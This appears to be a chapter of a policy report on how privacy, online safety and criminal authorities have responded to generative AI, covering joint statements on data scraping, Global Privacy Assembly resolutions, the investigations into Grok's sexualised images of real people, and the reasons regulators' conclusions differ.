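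The members also promised to tell one another about developments in their countries and called for coordinated enforcement. The Global Privacy Assembly's *Interim report on the work conducted by the AIWG members* (2024), by its working group on AI, includes a chapter on members' enforcement actions against generative AI systems, and others on new laws, guidance and support for companies.

### Scraping: advice to the websites that hold the data

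On 24 August 2023, twelve members of the enforcement working group published a joint statement on scraping. They were the authorities of Argentina, Australia, Britain, Canada, Colombia, Hong Kong, Jersey, Mexico, Morocco, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Global Regulators Highlight Potential Harms of Data Scraping and Best Practices* (2023). They addressed it to social media companies and operators of other websites that hold people's data, rather than to the companies that scrape it.

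The signatories recommended that websites put a team in charge of preventing scraping, watch for suspicious new accounts, and block or write to scrapers where appropriate. They invited companies to explain by 24 September how they met these expectations. Dentons noted that the authorities phrased the expectations as recommendations, although many are legal requirements in particular countries.

The authorities sent the statement to the owners of YouTube, TikTok, Facebook, LinkedIn, Weibo and X, but not to OpenAI. Several of these companies replied in writing or met the authorities online. They said they already used many of the recommended measures, such as limiting how many profiles an account can visit in an hour. They also described further measures, including random account addresses that make automated collection harder, and added that scrapers had begun using AI to imitate real users.

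Some companies admitted that they allow scraping under contract, for their own or others' commercial interests, and cannot easily tell whether the recipients keep to the agreed purposes. In response, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Concluding joint statement on data scraping and the protection of privacy* (2024) states that a contract cannot by itself make scraping lawful. A website also needs a lawful basis for giving others access to the data, has to tell people about this access, and should check that recipients respect the limits.

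The same expectations apply to small websites. The operator of a patients' forum, for example, should publish only as much sensitive information as it can adequately protect from unlawful scraping. If it cannot keep crawlers away from a woman's post about her epilepsy, it might have to put such posts behind a login. That would protect her better than a complaint to OpenAI after training, but would make the forum harder for other patients to find.

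Guernsey, Israel, Monaco and Spain had joined the original twelve by this second statement. No authority from the United States, Japan, South Korea, France, Germany, Italy or Ireland signed it. WSGR Data Advisor had suggested that American authorities were absent from the first statement because the US constitution's protection of free speech has led several states to exclude publicly available information from their privacy laws. This cannot explain the absence of Ireland or France, which apply the GDPR, as do the signatories Norway and Spain.

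In the second statement, the signatories also reminded social media companies that they must comply with privacy law when they train AI models on scraped data or on their own users' posts, but did not explain when such training would be lawful. A platform could therefore follow all the advice on keeping scrapers out and still train on its users' posts, as Meta and X had set out to do that year.

### The resolutions of 2025 and 2026

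Australia's privacy authority sponsored a resolution specifically on training data at the Global Privacy Assembly's meeting in Seoul in September 2025. The 15 co-sponsors included Canada's federal office and the authorities of France, Ireland and Italy. The *Resolution on the collection, use and disclosure of personal data* (2025) states that making data public does not automatically make it lawful to use. The members asked developers to consider whether they could train a model without personal data, and to prevent others from extracting such data from the finished model. They also expressed concern about companies that take personal data from other developers' models without a legal basis.

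The members resolved to coordinate enforcement and to ensure "a consistent standard" of protection in AI training. This was more ambitious than their call for coordination two years earlier. However, the Future of Privacy Forum observed that the resolution contains no specific proposals for shared terminology. The authorities would need shared terms to apply a consistent standard.

The FTC was the only member recorded as abstaining, and the text includes no explanation. Its abstention matters more than one vote normally would because most of the developers in these investigations are American.

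A second resolution that year, the Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on meaningful human oversight of decisions involving AI systems* (2025), was submitted by Canada's federal office, with British Columbia's among the co-sponsors. It contains practical tests, such as whether the person overseeing a system can act independently, understands its weaknesses and has enough resources. Authorities can use these tests to examine a company's procedures even though only some privacy laws give people a right to avoid fully automated decisions.

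In Brussels in November 2026, the Assembly also adopted resolutions on AI agents, AI in education, privacy-enhancing technologies, data protection in the fight against money laundering, and the exchange of best practice. CNIL's *AI and Education* describes the education resolution's 11 principles, which begin with the best interests of the child. The members made six commitments, such as raising awareness, encouraging further guidelines and sharing knowledge, but did not promise any investigations.

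### AI-generated images of real people

The *Joint Statement on AI-Generated Imagery and the Protection of Privacy* (2026) has the most signatories of the joint statements. Sixty-one authorities issued it on 23 February 2026, following the inquiries into Grok's sexualised images. They included the EDPB, Britain's ICO, the authorities of Ireland, France, Italy, South Korea and Brazil, and all four Canadian authorities that investigated OpenAI.

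They asked companies that develop or use image generators to do four things:

- prevent people from misusing personal information or creating intimate images without consent;
- explain what the system can do, which uses are acceptable and what happens to people who misuse it;
- give people an effective way to have harmful images removed, and respond quickly;
- add stronger protection for children, with information suited to their age.

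The statement does not mention Grok or any other product. The signatories noted that creating intimate images without consent can be a crime in many countries, but did not declare any company in breach.

No American authority signed, and neither did Japan's. Australia's federal office and Spain's national authority did not sign either, though the regional authorities of Queensland, the Basque Country and Catalonia did. Australia's federal office had sponsored the resolution on training data only five months earlier, so its absence hardly shows that it opposes joint positions on AI.

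### Firm principles and flexible wording

In each of these texts, authorities combined firm principles with wording that leaves the legal details to each country.

| Text | Firm position | Wording that leaves room |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution on generative AI, 2023 | Developers must assess the privacy impact before training on personal data | They must identify a legal basis "where required under relevant legislation" |
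| Second scraping statement, 2024 | A contract alone cannot make scraping lawful | Companies must obtain consent "where required by law" |
| Resolution on training data, 2025 | Public availability alone does not make use lawful | People can exercise their rights "where provided by law" |
| Statement on AI-generated images, 2026 | Companies should have robust safeguards against misuse | "Specific legal requirements vary by jurisdiction" |

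The flexible wording allows authorities with different laws to support the same text. Japan's authority, for instance, could hardly have co-sponsored a resolution that required a GDPR-style legal basis everywhere, since Japanese law does not require one. A text that has to suit more countries can settle less about the points on which their laws differ.

The firm positions still rule out some arguments. An authority that supported the 2025 resolution would contradict itself if it accepted a developer's claim that anyone may use a post simply because it is public. Clearview had made much the same argument about photographs. But an authority that rejects this claim must still decide what would make the collection lawful.

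### One principle in two Canadian decisions

The May 2026 decisions on ChatGPT by the federal and British Columbia privacy offices in Canada show how much the principle on public data leaves undecided. The federal office had signed both scraping statements and co-sponsored the 2025 resolution. British Columbia's office had not signed the scraping statements, but it belonged to the Assembly and co-sponsored the resolution on human oversight at the same meeting.

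Both offices rejected the idea that OpenAI could use public posts without restriction. The federal office still accepted implied consent for later models, citing the masking filter and people's changed expectations, but British Columbia's commissioner held that neither the filter nor the changed expectations could satisfy the province's consent rules.

The Assembly's resolution is compatible with both decisions. The Assembly wrote that the legal basis "must always be assessed" in light of people's reasonable expectations, which resembles the federal reasoning. But it did not say that these expectations are enough on their own, and it also required collection to be lawful, which in British Columbia means meeting the provincial statute's conditions.

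The members could have ruled out one of these results only by agreeing on whether a filter can ever help justify scraping without consent. Just eight months before the Canadian decisions, they had promised a consistent standard for training. The two offices had shared all their evidence, so exchanging information better would not have removed the difference.

### Evidence of an effect

There is little evidence that these statements led companies to change their practices. The social media companies told the authorities that they already had many of the recommended protections against scraping, and the second statement lists no measure that a company introduced in response to the first. The available evidence also comes from the companies' own accounts of their practices.

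Hearing from the industry led the authorities to add advice on contracts, AI-assisted scraping and affordable tools for small websites. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada reported in *Global privacy authorities issue follow-up joint statement on data scraping* (2024) that regulators now better understood how difficult it is to distinguish scrapers from ordinary users.

WSGR Data Advisor had expected a sweep, in which regulators check many websites for compliance. The signatories instead thanked the companies for making it possible to set expectations without "formal, resource-intensive enforcement action". This approach saved both sides effort but produced no findings about any of the six companies. The signatories also warned that inadequate safeguards could lead to enforcement. A platform that received the statement in 2023 would now find it hard to claim that it did not know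 what regulators expected.

Each authority based its decision against OpenAI on its own statute, not on the joint statements. In its summary of the ChatGPT case, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada lists the statement on AI-generated images only as further reading for companies.

There is better evidence that authorities exchange information, though mostly about their general approaches. The signatories of the statement on images wrote that they "aim to share information" about enforcement, policy and education as far as their laws allow. The statement gives them no right to see each other's evidence, so secrecy rules still limit cooperation.

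Small authorities may gain the most from international work. Guernsey's data protection commissioner, Brent Homan, told the Guernsey Press that it gives his office early insight into new risks and access to expertise (*ODPA at Global Privacy Assembly*, 2026). An office of that size could hardly investigate OpenAI as thoroughly as the four Canadian authorities did, but it can learn from their findings before it faces a similar complaint.

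## Grok's sexualised images: privacy, online safety and criminal inquiries

In late December 2025, users of X began using Grok to turn ordinary photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised images. Within two months, privacy authorities, online safety regulators, prosecutors and state attorneys general had opened cases against X, xAI or both. By early December 2026, only Canada's federal privacy commissioner appears to have reached a final finding.

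### From an editing button to millions of images

Grok could generate images from August 2024 and edit photographs from spring 2025. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) reports that in July 2025 xAI introduced a new model, Grok Imagine, which was better at keeping a person's face recognisable. On 23 and 24 December, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures other people had posted. Users soon found harmless-looking words that got past the filters.

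People could reach Grok in three ways:

- **Grok on X** is a chatbot that X Corp. provides inside the platform. Other people see the result only if the user shares a link.
- **The @Grok account** belongs to xAI. Users tag it in a thread on X and it answers there, so in a public thread everyone can see the image.
- **Standalone Grok** is xAI's own app and website. The "Edit Image" button sent users to this website, and they could then post the result on X.

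The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including more than 23,000 of children. Press reports put the total for almost the same period at 1.8 million. Another group, AI Forensics, analysed 20,000 of Grok's images from the last week of December and found that over half showed people in minimal clothing and about 2 per cent showed people who looked 18 or younger. The Canadian office did not endorse any of these figures, but noted that the companies did not deny that such images existed.

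X told the office that by 6 March it had removed 126 posts after reports from users in Canada. That count leaves out images that nobody in Canada reported, so it is a poor measure of the scale. xAI said it had no reliable way to count the images from standalone Grok.

X and xAI say they began investigating on 28 December. On 8 January xAI blocked the @Grok account from producing sexualised images of identifiable people and limited image generation through that account to paying subscribers. It extended the block to Grok on X and standalone Grok on 14 January. X later reported that violations had fallen by about half. AI Forensics measured a steeper decline in the share of images showing people in minimal clothing, to about 10 per cent by mid-January, but many of those images would not have broken X's rules.

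The magazine *Wired* still found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website in June, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). A deepfake is a realistic image, video or recording made or altered with AI.

### The investigations and where they stand

| Authority | Type of law | Opened in 2026 | Directed at | Position in early December 2026 |
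|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris prosecutor | Criminal | 2 January, within an older inquiry | X, xAI, Elon Musk and X's former chief executive | With investigating judges |
| Ofcom, Britain | Online safety | 12 January | X | Open, narrowed to illegal content |
| California attorney general | State civil and criminal law | 14 January | xAI | No announced outcome |
| Canada's federal privacy commissioner | Privacy | 15 January | X and xAI | Breach, unresolved |
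| European Commission | Online safety | 26 January | X | No decision |
| ICO, Britain | Privacy | 3 February | X and xAI | No announced decision |
| Data Protection Commission, Ireland | Privacy | 17 February | X | No announced decision |
| Virginia and Oregon attorneys general | Consumer protection and other state law | 23 November | SpaceX, which owns X and xAI | Lawsuits pending |

**Online safety.** Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened its investigation a week later. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* records that Ofcom planned to test X and Grok in February and March, using its own accounts and devices.

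Ofcom reported in the 14 October update to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) that accounts whose users had not proved they were adults could sometimes still access pornography behind X's age checks. X fixed this after Ofcom raised it. Ofcom then set aside the part of the case about protecting children from harmful content, without making findings on it.

This was an improvement, but Ofcom acknowledged that the flaw was not directly related to the reports about Grok. Ofcom is still examining whether X did enough to protect people from illegal content, including intimate images shared without consent and child sexual abuse material. If Ofcom has reasonable grounds to believe that X broke the law, it will issue provisional findings, and X can respond to them. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10 per cent of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

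Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, opened its own investigation into X's age checks in September (*Investigation commenced into X under Online Safety Code*, 2026). Two regulators had similar concerns about X within a few weeks, but one dropped the matter when X made changes, while the Irish regulator had just begun a formal case.

The European Commission is investigating whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform. The Digital Services Act also required X to send the Commission a special risk report before introducing functions with a critical impact on those risks (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a risk,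 and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

The Commission had still not decided the case on 3 December, when it issued preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements, in proceedings it had opened in April 2024. At that pace, preliminary findings on Grok would not come until 2028. A final decision against X could bring a fine of up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, the limit given in the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026).

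Italy's data protection authority warned in January that making sexualised images like Grok's could seriously violate the GDPR and might be a crime. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* argues that the scandal changed how regulators understood the problem. European authorities treated the images as potentially unlawful uses of personal data, as well as harmful content that a platform should remove. On this view, a breach can occur when Grok processes someone's photograph, even if nobody posts the result.

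The Irish authority is examining whether X had a legal basis, built in data protection from the start and carried out the required impact assessment (Data Protection Commission (2026)). The ICO's inquiry covers Grok's development and use, and could lead to a fine of up to £17.5 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover (ICO (2026)). In November, in a matter separate from the sexualised images, X suspended training on other people's data gathered by its AI agent, Grok Bot, at the Irish authority's request, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*.

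**Criminal law.** French prosecutors were already investigating X over its algorithms when two members of parliament complained to them about the images. The prosecutors added the complaint to that inquiry on 2 January. Police searched X's Paris office with Europol, the EU's police agency, on 3 February, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026).

Musk did not appear for questioning on 20 April. In May the prosecutor handed the case to investigating judges and asked them to place Musk, former chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation (Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026)). Being under formal investigation can lead to a trial but is not a finding of guilt. The suspected offences include complicity in distributing child sexual abuse material. Musk had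 called the original inquiry politically motivated.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, ordered xAI on 16 January to stop producing the sexualised images and to confirm within five days what it was doing about them. His letter cited state laws that include criminal provisions, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*.

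The first state lawsuits came ten months later. Virginia and Oregon allege that SpaceX misled people about Grok's safety and promoted its "spicy mode" without proper safeguards (Stanciuc, 2026, *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes*). Virginia is asking for up to $2,500 per violation (Blair and Lewis, 2026, *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes*), so the total would depend heavily on what the court counts as one violation.

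Malaysia blocked Grok in January and restored access in the week before 26 January. Indonesia also restricted access, and required better content moderation and formal registration of the service before it would reopen. Brazilian authorities gave xAI 30 days to stop the images. India warned X that it could lose legal protections. In response, X blocked more than 3,500 items and deleted over 600 accounts, but Jahangir reports that Indian officials were dissatisfied because X had not addressed the policy failures behind the images. Australia's online safety regulator asked X for information without opening a formal case.

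### Canada's finding against both companies

Canada's federal privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, published his findings on 11 June 2026, less than five months after opening the case, whereas the ChatGPT investigation had taken three years. This time the federal office did not investigate jointly with Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta, and it relied on the companies' written answers and public sources.

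The office found that neither X Corp. nor xAI had valid consent to use people's images in this way, and that a reasonable person would not consider their purpose appropriate.

It first decided that a sexualised deepfake is the personal information of the person it depicts, because it appears to be about that person even though the scene is false. The companies needed express consent because the images are sensitive, can cause serious harm and are not something people expect when they post a photograph.

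X and xAI had no process for obtaining this consent and argued that they did not need one. They said that the user who writes the prompt, rather than the companies, collects and uses the personal information, and does so for personal or artistic purposes that the federal statute does not cover. OpenAI had made a similar argument about ChatGPT's answers.

The office replied that although users supply the prompts and photographs, the companies collect this material and process it with a tool they built, host and offer commercially. It added that xAI's own privacy policy lists prompts, uploaded images and Grok's output as information the company may collect.

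This reasoning is persuasive for a service that runs on the company's servers. It would be harder to apply to a developer that publishes an image model for people to run on their own computers, because the developer would not receive the photograph or the prompt.

Whether the companies had an appropriate purpose was a more difficult question. Both said they had never intended to produce sexualised deepfakes, and the office accepted that they had a genuine business interest in offering an image generator. But it held that this interest did not extend to a generator that allows such images without consent. It therefore judged the companies partly on the foreseeable uses of their product, not only on their intentions. Samra, a lawyer at the Canadian firm Gowling WLG, warns other developers that they too may be accountable for foreseeable misuse.

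Almost any image generator can be misused by someone determined enough, so a great deal depends on how good the safeguards must be. The office did not set a threshold. It did not need one to decide this case, because the companies' preparation had obvious gaps:

- X Corp. had assessed the privacy risks of an earlier image model, but did not update the assessment to cover Grok Imagine until March 2026.
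- xAI had assessed Grok in general but not the @Grok account, which it regarded as just another way to reach the same functions. The office objected that @Grok publishes its images to everyone who can see the thread.
- xAI had foreseen that someone might use Grok for sexual exploitation or blackmail, but rated occasional sexualised deepfakes as a low risk. It had not considered that large numbers of people might make them at once.

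The office also criticised the companies for taking more than ten days to introduce technical restrictions after starting their crisis procedure. X reported a reduction by half but did not give the original number, so the office could not tell what the reduction meant.

The main recommendation was to suspend Grok Imagine on all products until the companies could show that their safeguards worked. The companies refused, saying that their new measures made a suspension unnecessary. These measures included better detection of requests to remove clothing and a ban on image generation by non-paying users in one part of standalone Grok.

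They disagreed with the findings but accepted the other recommendations. They promised yearly audits by an independent third party, regular monitoring for deepfakes that get past the safeguards, and a formal process for anticipating privacy problems in new products. They will also send the office quarterly reports with statistics.

Dufresne classified the complaint as well-founded and unresolved, a month after calling the federal part of the ChatGPT case conditionally resolved. Like OpenAI, X and xAI had made commitments, but they had not shown that their safeguards were effective, and they would not stop the service in the meantime. Dufresne told The Canadian Press that he could not force them to stop it.

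### Developer, platform or user

xAI develops Grok and X runs the platform, but they have had the same parent company since March 2025. SpaceX acquired that parent in February 2026. Some legal commentary treats X and xAI as one. SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026), for instance, describes Grok as a tool developed by the provider of X. The distinction still matters in law, because some statutes regulate a particular kind of service and not the group that owns it.

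Suppose a man asks Grok to sexualise a colleague's holiday photograph from X. If he does so by tagging @Grok in a public thread, the image appears on X, and Britain's Online Safety Act requires X to deal with it. If he makes the image on Grok's website and keeps it, Ofcom generally cannot investigate its creation. The act covers chatbot images only if users can share them with other users of the service, they come from an internet search, or they are pornographic. For pornographic images, the main requirement is an age check.

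Ofcom (2026) explained in February that this was why it was investigating X but could not investigate xAI over the creation of illegal images by standalone Grok. It was still considering a case about xAI's age checks. The "Edit Image" button shows how awkward this division is. A user could start on X and create the image on xAI's website, where Ofcom could not pursue its creation. Posting the image on X would then bring it back under the act.

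The Digital Services Act case has a similar problem because the Commission is examining Grok as part of X. Vergnolle argues that each version of Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X had to include it in its risk reports. She wants the Commission to rule that platforms cannot leave out integrated services at will. Her argument is strongest for @Grok and the chatbot inside X. It is weaker for the separate app when used alone, although the editing button connected even that app to X.

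Privacy law can reach both companies more easily because it applies to whoever decides why and how to use personal data. Canada and Britain therefore opened cases against both X and xAI. Ireland named only X's Irish company, for which it is the lead authority, and limited its inquiry to Grok's functions within the platform. An Irish decision might therefore not cover the man's private use of Grok's website, although the Canadian finding does.

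French prosecutors are pursuing the companies and their executives, and do not have to choose between developer and platform. But criminal law has demanding standards, which may make it difficult to prove the link between a company's choices and a user's offence. Virginia's consumer protection claim depends on what the companies told people about Grok's safeguards, so it matters less which of them ran the model.

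The companies put the responsibility on users. In July xAI sued a 67-year-old man in Texas, accusing him of using Grok to sexualise images of adults and children (24matins' *Un utilisateur de Grok poursuivi par xAI après des demandes de deepfakes* (2026)). When Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, the company replied that users had deliberately broken its terms and worked to bypass its safeguards, according to Bearing Drift's *States Escalate AI Deepfake Crackdown as Oregon and Virginia Sue SpaceX* (2026).

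Users can be responsible for the images they make, and since 6 February it has been unlawful in Britain to create or request an intimate image of someone without their consent. But a user's guilt does not settle whether xAI should have made the offence so easy to commit. After xAI tightened its filters, @Grok stopped answering many of these requests, which suggests that the company could have done more before the launch.

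New rules may close some of the gaps. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in the first week of December 2026, and the British government is considering how to regulate chatbots. A ban on the tool itself could make it matter less whether Grok belongs to X. Vergnolle doubts that more rules are the best answer while regulators have yet to enforce the existing ones.

### At the same time, but not together?

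Jahangir argued on 26 January that regulators were pursuing Grok and X at the same time but separately, under different laws and on different timetables. Her article appeared before several of the main investigations began, and there is now more evidence of cooperation.

Most of the evidence of coordination comes from within individual countries. Ofcom and the ICO reported that they were in close contact over Grok, and both belong to a forum where British digital regulators coordinate their work. In Brazil, three public bodies issued a joint warning.

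Thirty-five American attorneys general wrote jointly to xAI in January, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition* (2026). They wanted the company to remove existing images, act against the users responsible and let all X users decide whether Grok could edit their content. Virginia and Oregon filed separate but coordinated lawsuits and hired the same outside law firm.

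There is less evidence of cooperation across borders. Europol took part in the Paris search, the ICO said it was working with international regulators, and 61 privacy authorities signed the February statement on AI-generated images. But no two countries announced a joint investigation, and the Canadian office does not mention any evidence from foreign authorities in its findings. Authorities probably shared some information confidentially. South Korea's online content regulator had earlier suggested that the Global Online Safety Regulators Network could one day lead joint investigations, but the network did not lead one into Grok.

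Jahangir's description therefore still fits the international response, though not what happened within Britain, Brazil or the United States. A joint international case would have been difficult anyway, because Canada's privacy commissioner needed to know whether the companies had consent, while Ofcom needs to know how X assessed risks and removed illegal posts. The regulators could still have shared useful evidence, such as xAI's internal tests, the dates of its restrictions and the number of images it produced, for which the Canadian office never obtained a reliable count.

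The regulators may have had some effect by acting at the same time, even without a common plan. xAI introduced its first restrictions three days after Ofcom contacted X, and extended them on the day California announced its investigation. In the same fortnight, the company was also under pressure from the French inquiry, public anger and the threat of losing subscribers and advertisers, so the restrictions can't be attributed to any single regulator.

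## Why the conclusions differ

In its summary of the ChatGPT case, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada attributes the regulators' four outcomes to "the differences in the laws that they enforce".

But regulators also have different powers, examine different periods and models, and get different levels of cooperation from companies. Nearly all of these factors differed between Italy's fine on OpenAI and Canada's joint report, so comparing those two cases cannot show which factors led to the different conclusions. Comparing cases that have more in common is more informative.

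| Comparison | What was the same | What differed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's four authorities on ChatGPT | Company, models, evidence, date | Statute, power to issue orders | All found breaches but disagreed on whether OpenAI had resolved them |
| Britain and Australia on Clearview | Company, evidence | Statute, power to fine | Both ordered deletion; Britain also fined Clearview |
| Italy and South Korea on ChatGPT | Company, leak, failure to report it as the law required | Law, regulator | Two fines of very different sizes |
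| Italy and other EEA authorities on ChatGPT's launch | Company, product, GDPR | Whether and when each authority acted | One final decision, which a court annulled |
| Ireland, Hamburg and the Cologne court on Meta | Company, training plan, GDPR, month | Role and procedure of each body | Ireland did not object, Hamburg opened and dropped a procedure, and the court ruled for Meta |

### The wording of the law

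The four Canadian authorities examined seven issues, which makes 28 possible findings. They found a full breach in 25 cases. The wording of the law explains the other three well, because two of the statutes impose narrower duties. Quebec's authority made no finding on openness or accuracy, and British Columbia's commissioner found an accuracy breach only for some uses.

Differences between the statutes had a larger effect on whether the authorities thought OpenAI had put things right. In the joint report, published by the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta, the commissioners of British Columbia and Alberta say that they also took a pragmatic and flexible approach, but "did not have the latitude" to interpret their statutes as broadly as the federal office interpreted PIPEDA. The federal office had cited a 2025 decision in which the Supreme Court of Canada held that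 statutes are not "frozen in time" and can evolve with technology. That principle helps interpret an open term like implied consent, but it cannot override British Columbia's explicit requirement that people gave their information to the organisation for the purpose in question.

Two regulators can agree that a developer cannot ask everyone on the web for permission and still disagree on whether scraping can be lawful, because their statutes offer different alternatives to consent. Hengesbaugh's *Web scraping for generative AI is subject to the GDPR* notes that the European Data Protection Board approved guidelines on the practice in July 2026. The Board considers that consent will probably be unavailable for scraped data, according to Sidley's *What Do the European Data Protection Board’s Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* (2026). British Columbia's commissioner similarly concluded that OpenAI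 could not obtain consent for the data it had scraped. A developer without consent can try to rely on legitimate interests under the GDPR, but British Columbia's statute has no such general alternative.

Differences in the wording of laws cannot explain why European authorities acted differently under the same law, the GDPR. These differences also do not fully explain the Canadian outcome, because PIPEDA allowed, but did not require, the federal office to accept implied consent.

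### Who may act

All the EEA authorities applied the GDPR to the same launch of ChatGPT, but only Italy's published a final decision. The rules on which authority is competent explain part of this difference. Once OpenAI had a recognised Irish establishment, several authorities sent their files to Ireland. The Tribunale Ordinario di Roma annulled Italy's decision because Italy had not sent Ireland the whole case. The court left each side to pay its own costs, partly because the questions were new.

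The competence rules explain why cases moved to Ireland and why Italy's fine was not upheld, but not why most authorities had not reached a decision before the move. More than 14 months passed between ChatGPT's launch and Ireland's recognition of OpenAI's establishment there. During that time every national authority could act for its own territory, but only Italy restricted the service. Ireland has been the lead authority ever since, and it has not published a decision on the launch either.

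The other cases also suggest that clear jurisdiction is not enough to produce an agreed conclusion. Nobody disputed that Ireland was the lead authority for Meta, yet it made no finding on whether Meta's training was lawful. In Canada, OpenAI's objections to jurisdiction failed and all four authorities issued decisions, but they disagreed.

### The period and conduct examined

Canada's federal office rejected implied consent for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but accepted it for later models. It applied the same statute each time, but by the later models OpenAI had added safeguards and the public knew more about chatbots. Italy's decision mainly concerned OpenAI's conduct up to 30 March 2023, so its findings are compatible with the federal office's acceptance of the newer models, even though the two may look like opposite verdicts on ChatGPT.

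The Canadian regulators' conclusions also differ partly because they did not all rule on the same models. British Columbia and Alberta declined to decide whether later models complied, so their "unresolved" outcomes do not directly contradict the federal office's view of those models. But the two provincial commissioners also said that better safeguards and changing expectations cannot establish consent under their statutes, so they would disagree with the federal office on that point even if they had all examined the same model.

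Timing explains much less of the difference between Italy and South Korea. Their decisions came 15 months apart, but both penalised OpenAI over its reporting of the March 2023 leak. Italy did so because OpenAI had not notified its authority, and South Korea because OpenAI had missed the 24-hour reporting deadline. OpenAI had improved ChatGPT before the Korean decision, which may be why South Korea considered recommendations sufficient for the company's other shortcomings, but those improvements could not correct either reporting failure.

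Regulators may also reach different conclusions because they are judging data from different sources. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) notes that the European taskforce based its main findings on OpenAI's scraping of other companies' websites, while Meta and X used posts on their own platforms. Ireland's milder treatment of Meta is therefore weak evidence that it would have been more lenient than Italy towards OpenAI.

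### The remedies available

Britain and Australia both found that Clearview had broken their laws and ordered it to delete data. Britain's ICO also used its power to impose a fine. The regulators' different powers explain why Britain fined Clearview but not the size of the fine, because the ICO cut the provisional amount by more than half while its powers stayed the same.

South Korea's privacy commission gave OpenAI a small fine because it chose to penalise only the late report, whereas Italy also penalised the other problems. The commission has the power to impose larger fines, and has fined Meta billions of won.

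The strongest evidence against legal powers as the explanation comes from Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta, whose authorities could issue binding orders in both cases. All three did so against Clearview in 2021 but chose recommendations and monitoring for OpenAI in 2026. Clearview had rejected most of what they asked, whereas OpenAI disputed their findings but promised changes. The companies' responses are therefore a more likely reason for the difference.

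### Interpretation and bargaining

In May 2025 Ireland's authority, Hamburg's commissioner and the Cologne court all considered Meta's plan under the GDPR. None of them rejected legitimate interests in principle. The court and the commissioner disagreed mainly about the date from which users should have expected the training, which the court put at 26 June 2024 and the commissioner at about 27 May 2025. A Facebook user who posted in January 2025 should therefore have expected the training according to the court but not the commissioner.

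The GDPR contains neither date. The EDPB had described how to assess people's expectations, but its opinion left national authorities leeway, as Euronews (2024) reported. This comparison is therefore strong evidence that regulators and judges reach different results because they interpret the same rule differently. But their roles also differed. Ireland was negotiating safeguards, Hamburg could impose only a temporary measure, and the court was deciding an urgent application on limited evidence.

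A company's willingness to make changes can matter as much as the regulator's interpretation of the law. Canada's federal office called its part of the ChatGPT case conditionally resolved and, five weeks later, called the Grok case unresolved. The same statute applied in both cases, and the office could not issue orders in either. OpenAI had satisfied the office that its new safeguards were adequate, but X and xAI had not, and they refused to suspend image generation. Grok's images also posed a different and more immediate danger, so the companies' responses cannot fully explain the different conclusions.

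### Nineteen guidelines on training data

Guidelines show how regulators interpret the law before they negotiate with a particular company. *How the Legal Basis for AI Training is Framed* (2026), an article by Wenlong Li, Yueming Zhang, Qingqing Zheng and Aolan Li in *International Data Privacy Law*, compares 19 guidelines issued between 2020 and 2024 in Europe, Asia, Australia and the Americas. The article also examines public enforcement actions against AI companies, according to PPC Land (2026), and identifies three degrees of agreement.

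Most authorities agree that people should be able to object to the use of their data for training, and that a developer's interests should not override the objection. They still differ in emphasis. The EDPB implies that an opt-out is essential, while Spain's authority treats it as best practice.

All 19 guidelines recognise legitimate interests as a relevant legal basis, but they differ on the role of consent. Australia requires explicit consent for sensitive data such as photographs and recordings. Singapore and ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries, present consent as the default but accept legitimate interests in practice. France's regulator thinks mass scraping for AI training usually goes beyond what people reasonably expect.

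**There is little agreement on how much data is necessary.** Under most guidelines, developers should use only the data they strictly need, but they have no benchmark for how much that is. Regulators also rarely penalise developers for collecting too much.

The individual cases fit this pattern. Italy, Brazil and Ireland all obtained better ways for people to object, and Brazil's authority made Meta cut the number of clicks needed to object from eight to three. None of the authorities in these cases has set a similarly precise limit on how much personal data may remain in a training set. Counting clicks is much easier than establishing how much worse a model would be without a million forum posts.

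The study also describes how one regulator, Britain's ICO, changed its interpretation. In earlier guidance, it played down the need to justify scraping in detail because it thought the alternatives were impractical. It later told developers that they had to justify their approach, especially if they scraped the web. Different legal wording or powers are unlikely to explain this reversal.

Li and his co-authors warn that legitimate interests could become "little more than a formality", because regulators often settle for minimal safeguards when they intervene. The Cross-Border Data Forum article is more favourable about Ireland's work with Meta, saying that Meta's final conditions "bore little resemblance to its original proposal". Both assessments can be right, because Meta changed its plan considerably but the Irish authority did not publish a decision on whether Meta had passed the legal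 test.

The researchers found that regulators agreed more about DeepSeek, and attributed this to greater concern about data flows to China. Canada and Australia, for example, banned DeepSeek from government devices. Regulators with different laws may therefore have similar concerns about a company because of its home country, even if their remedies differ.

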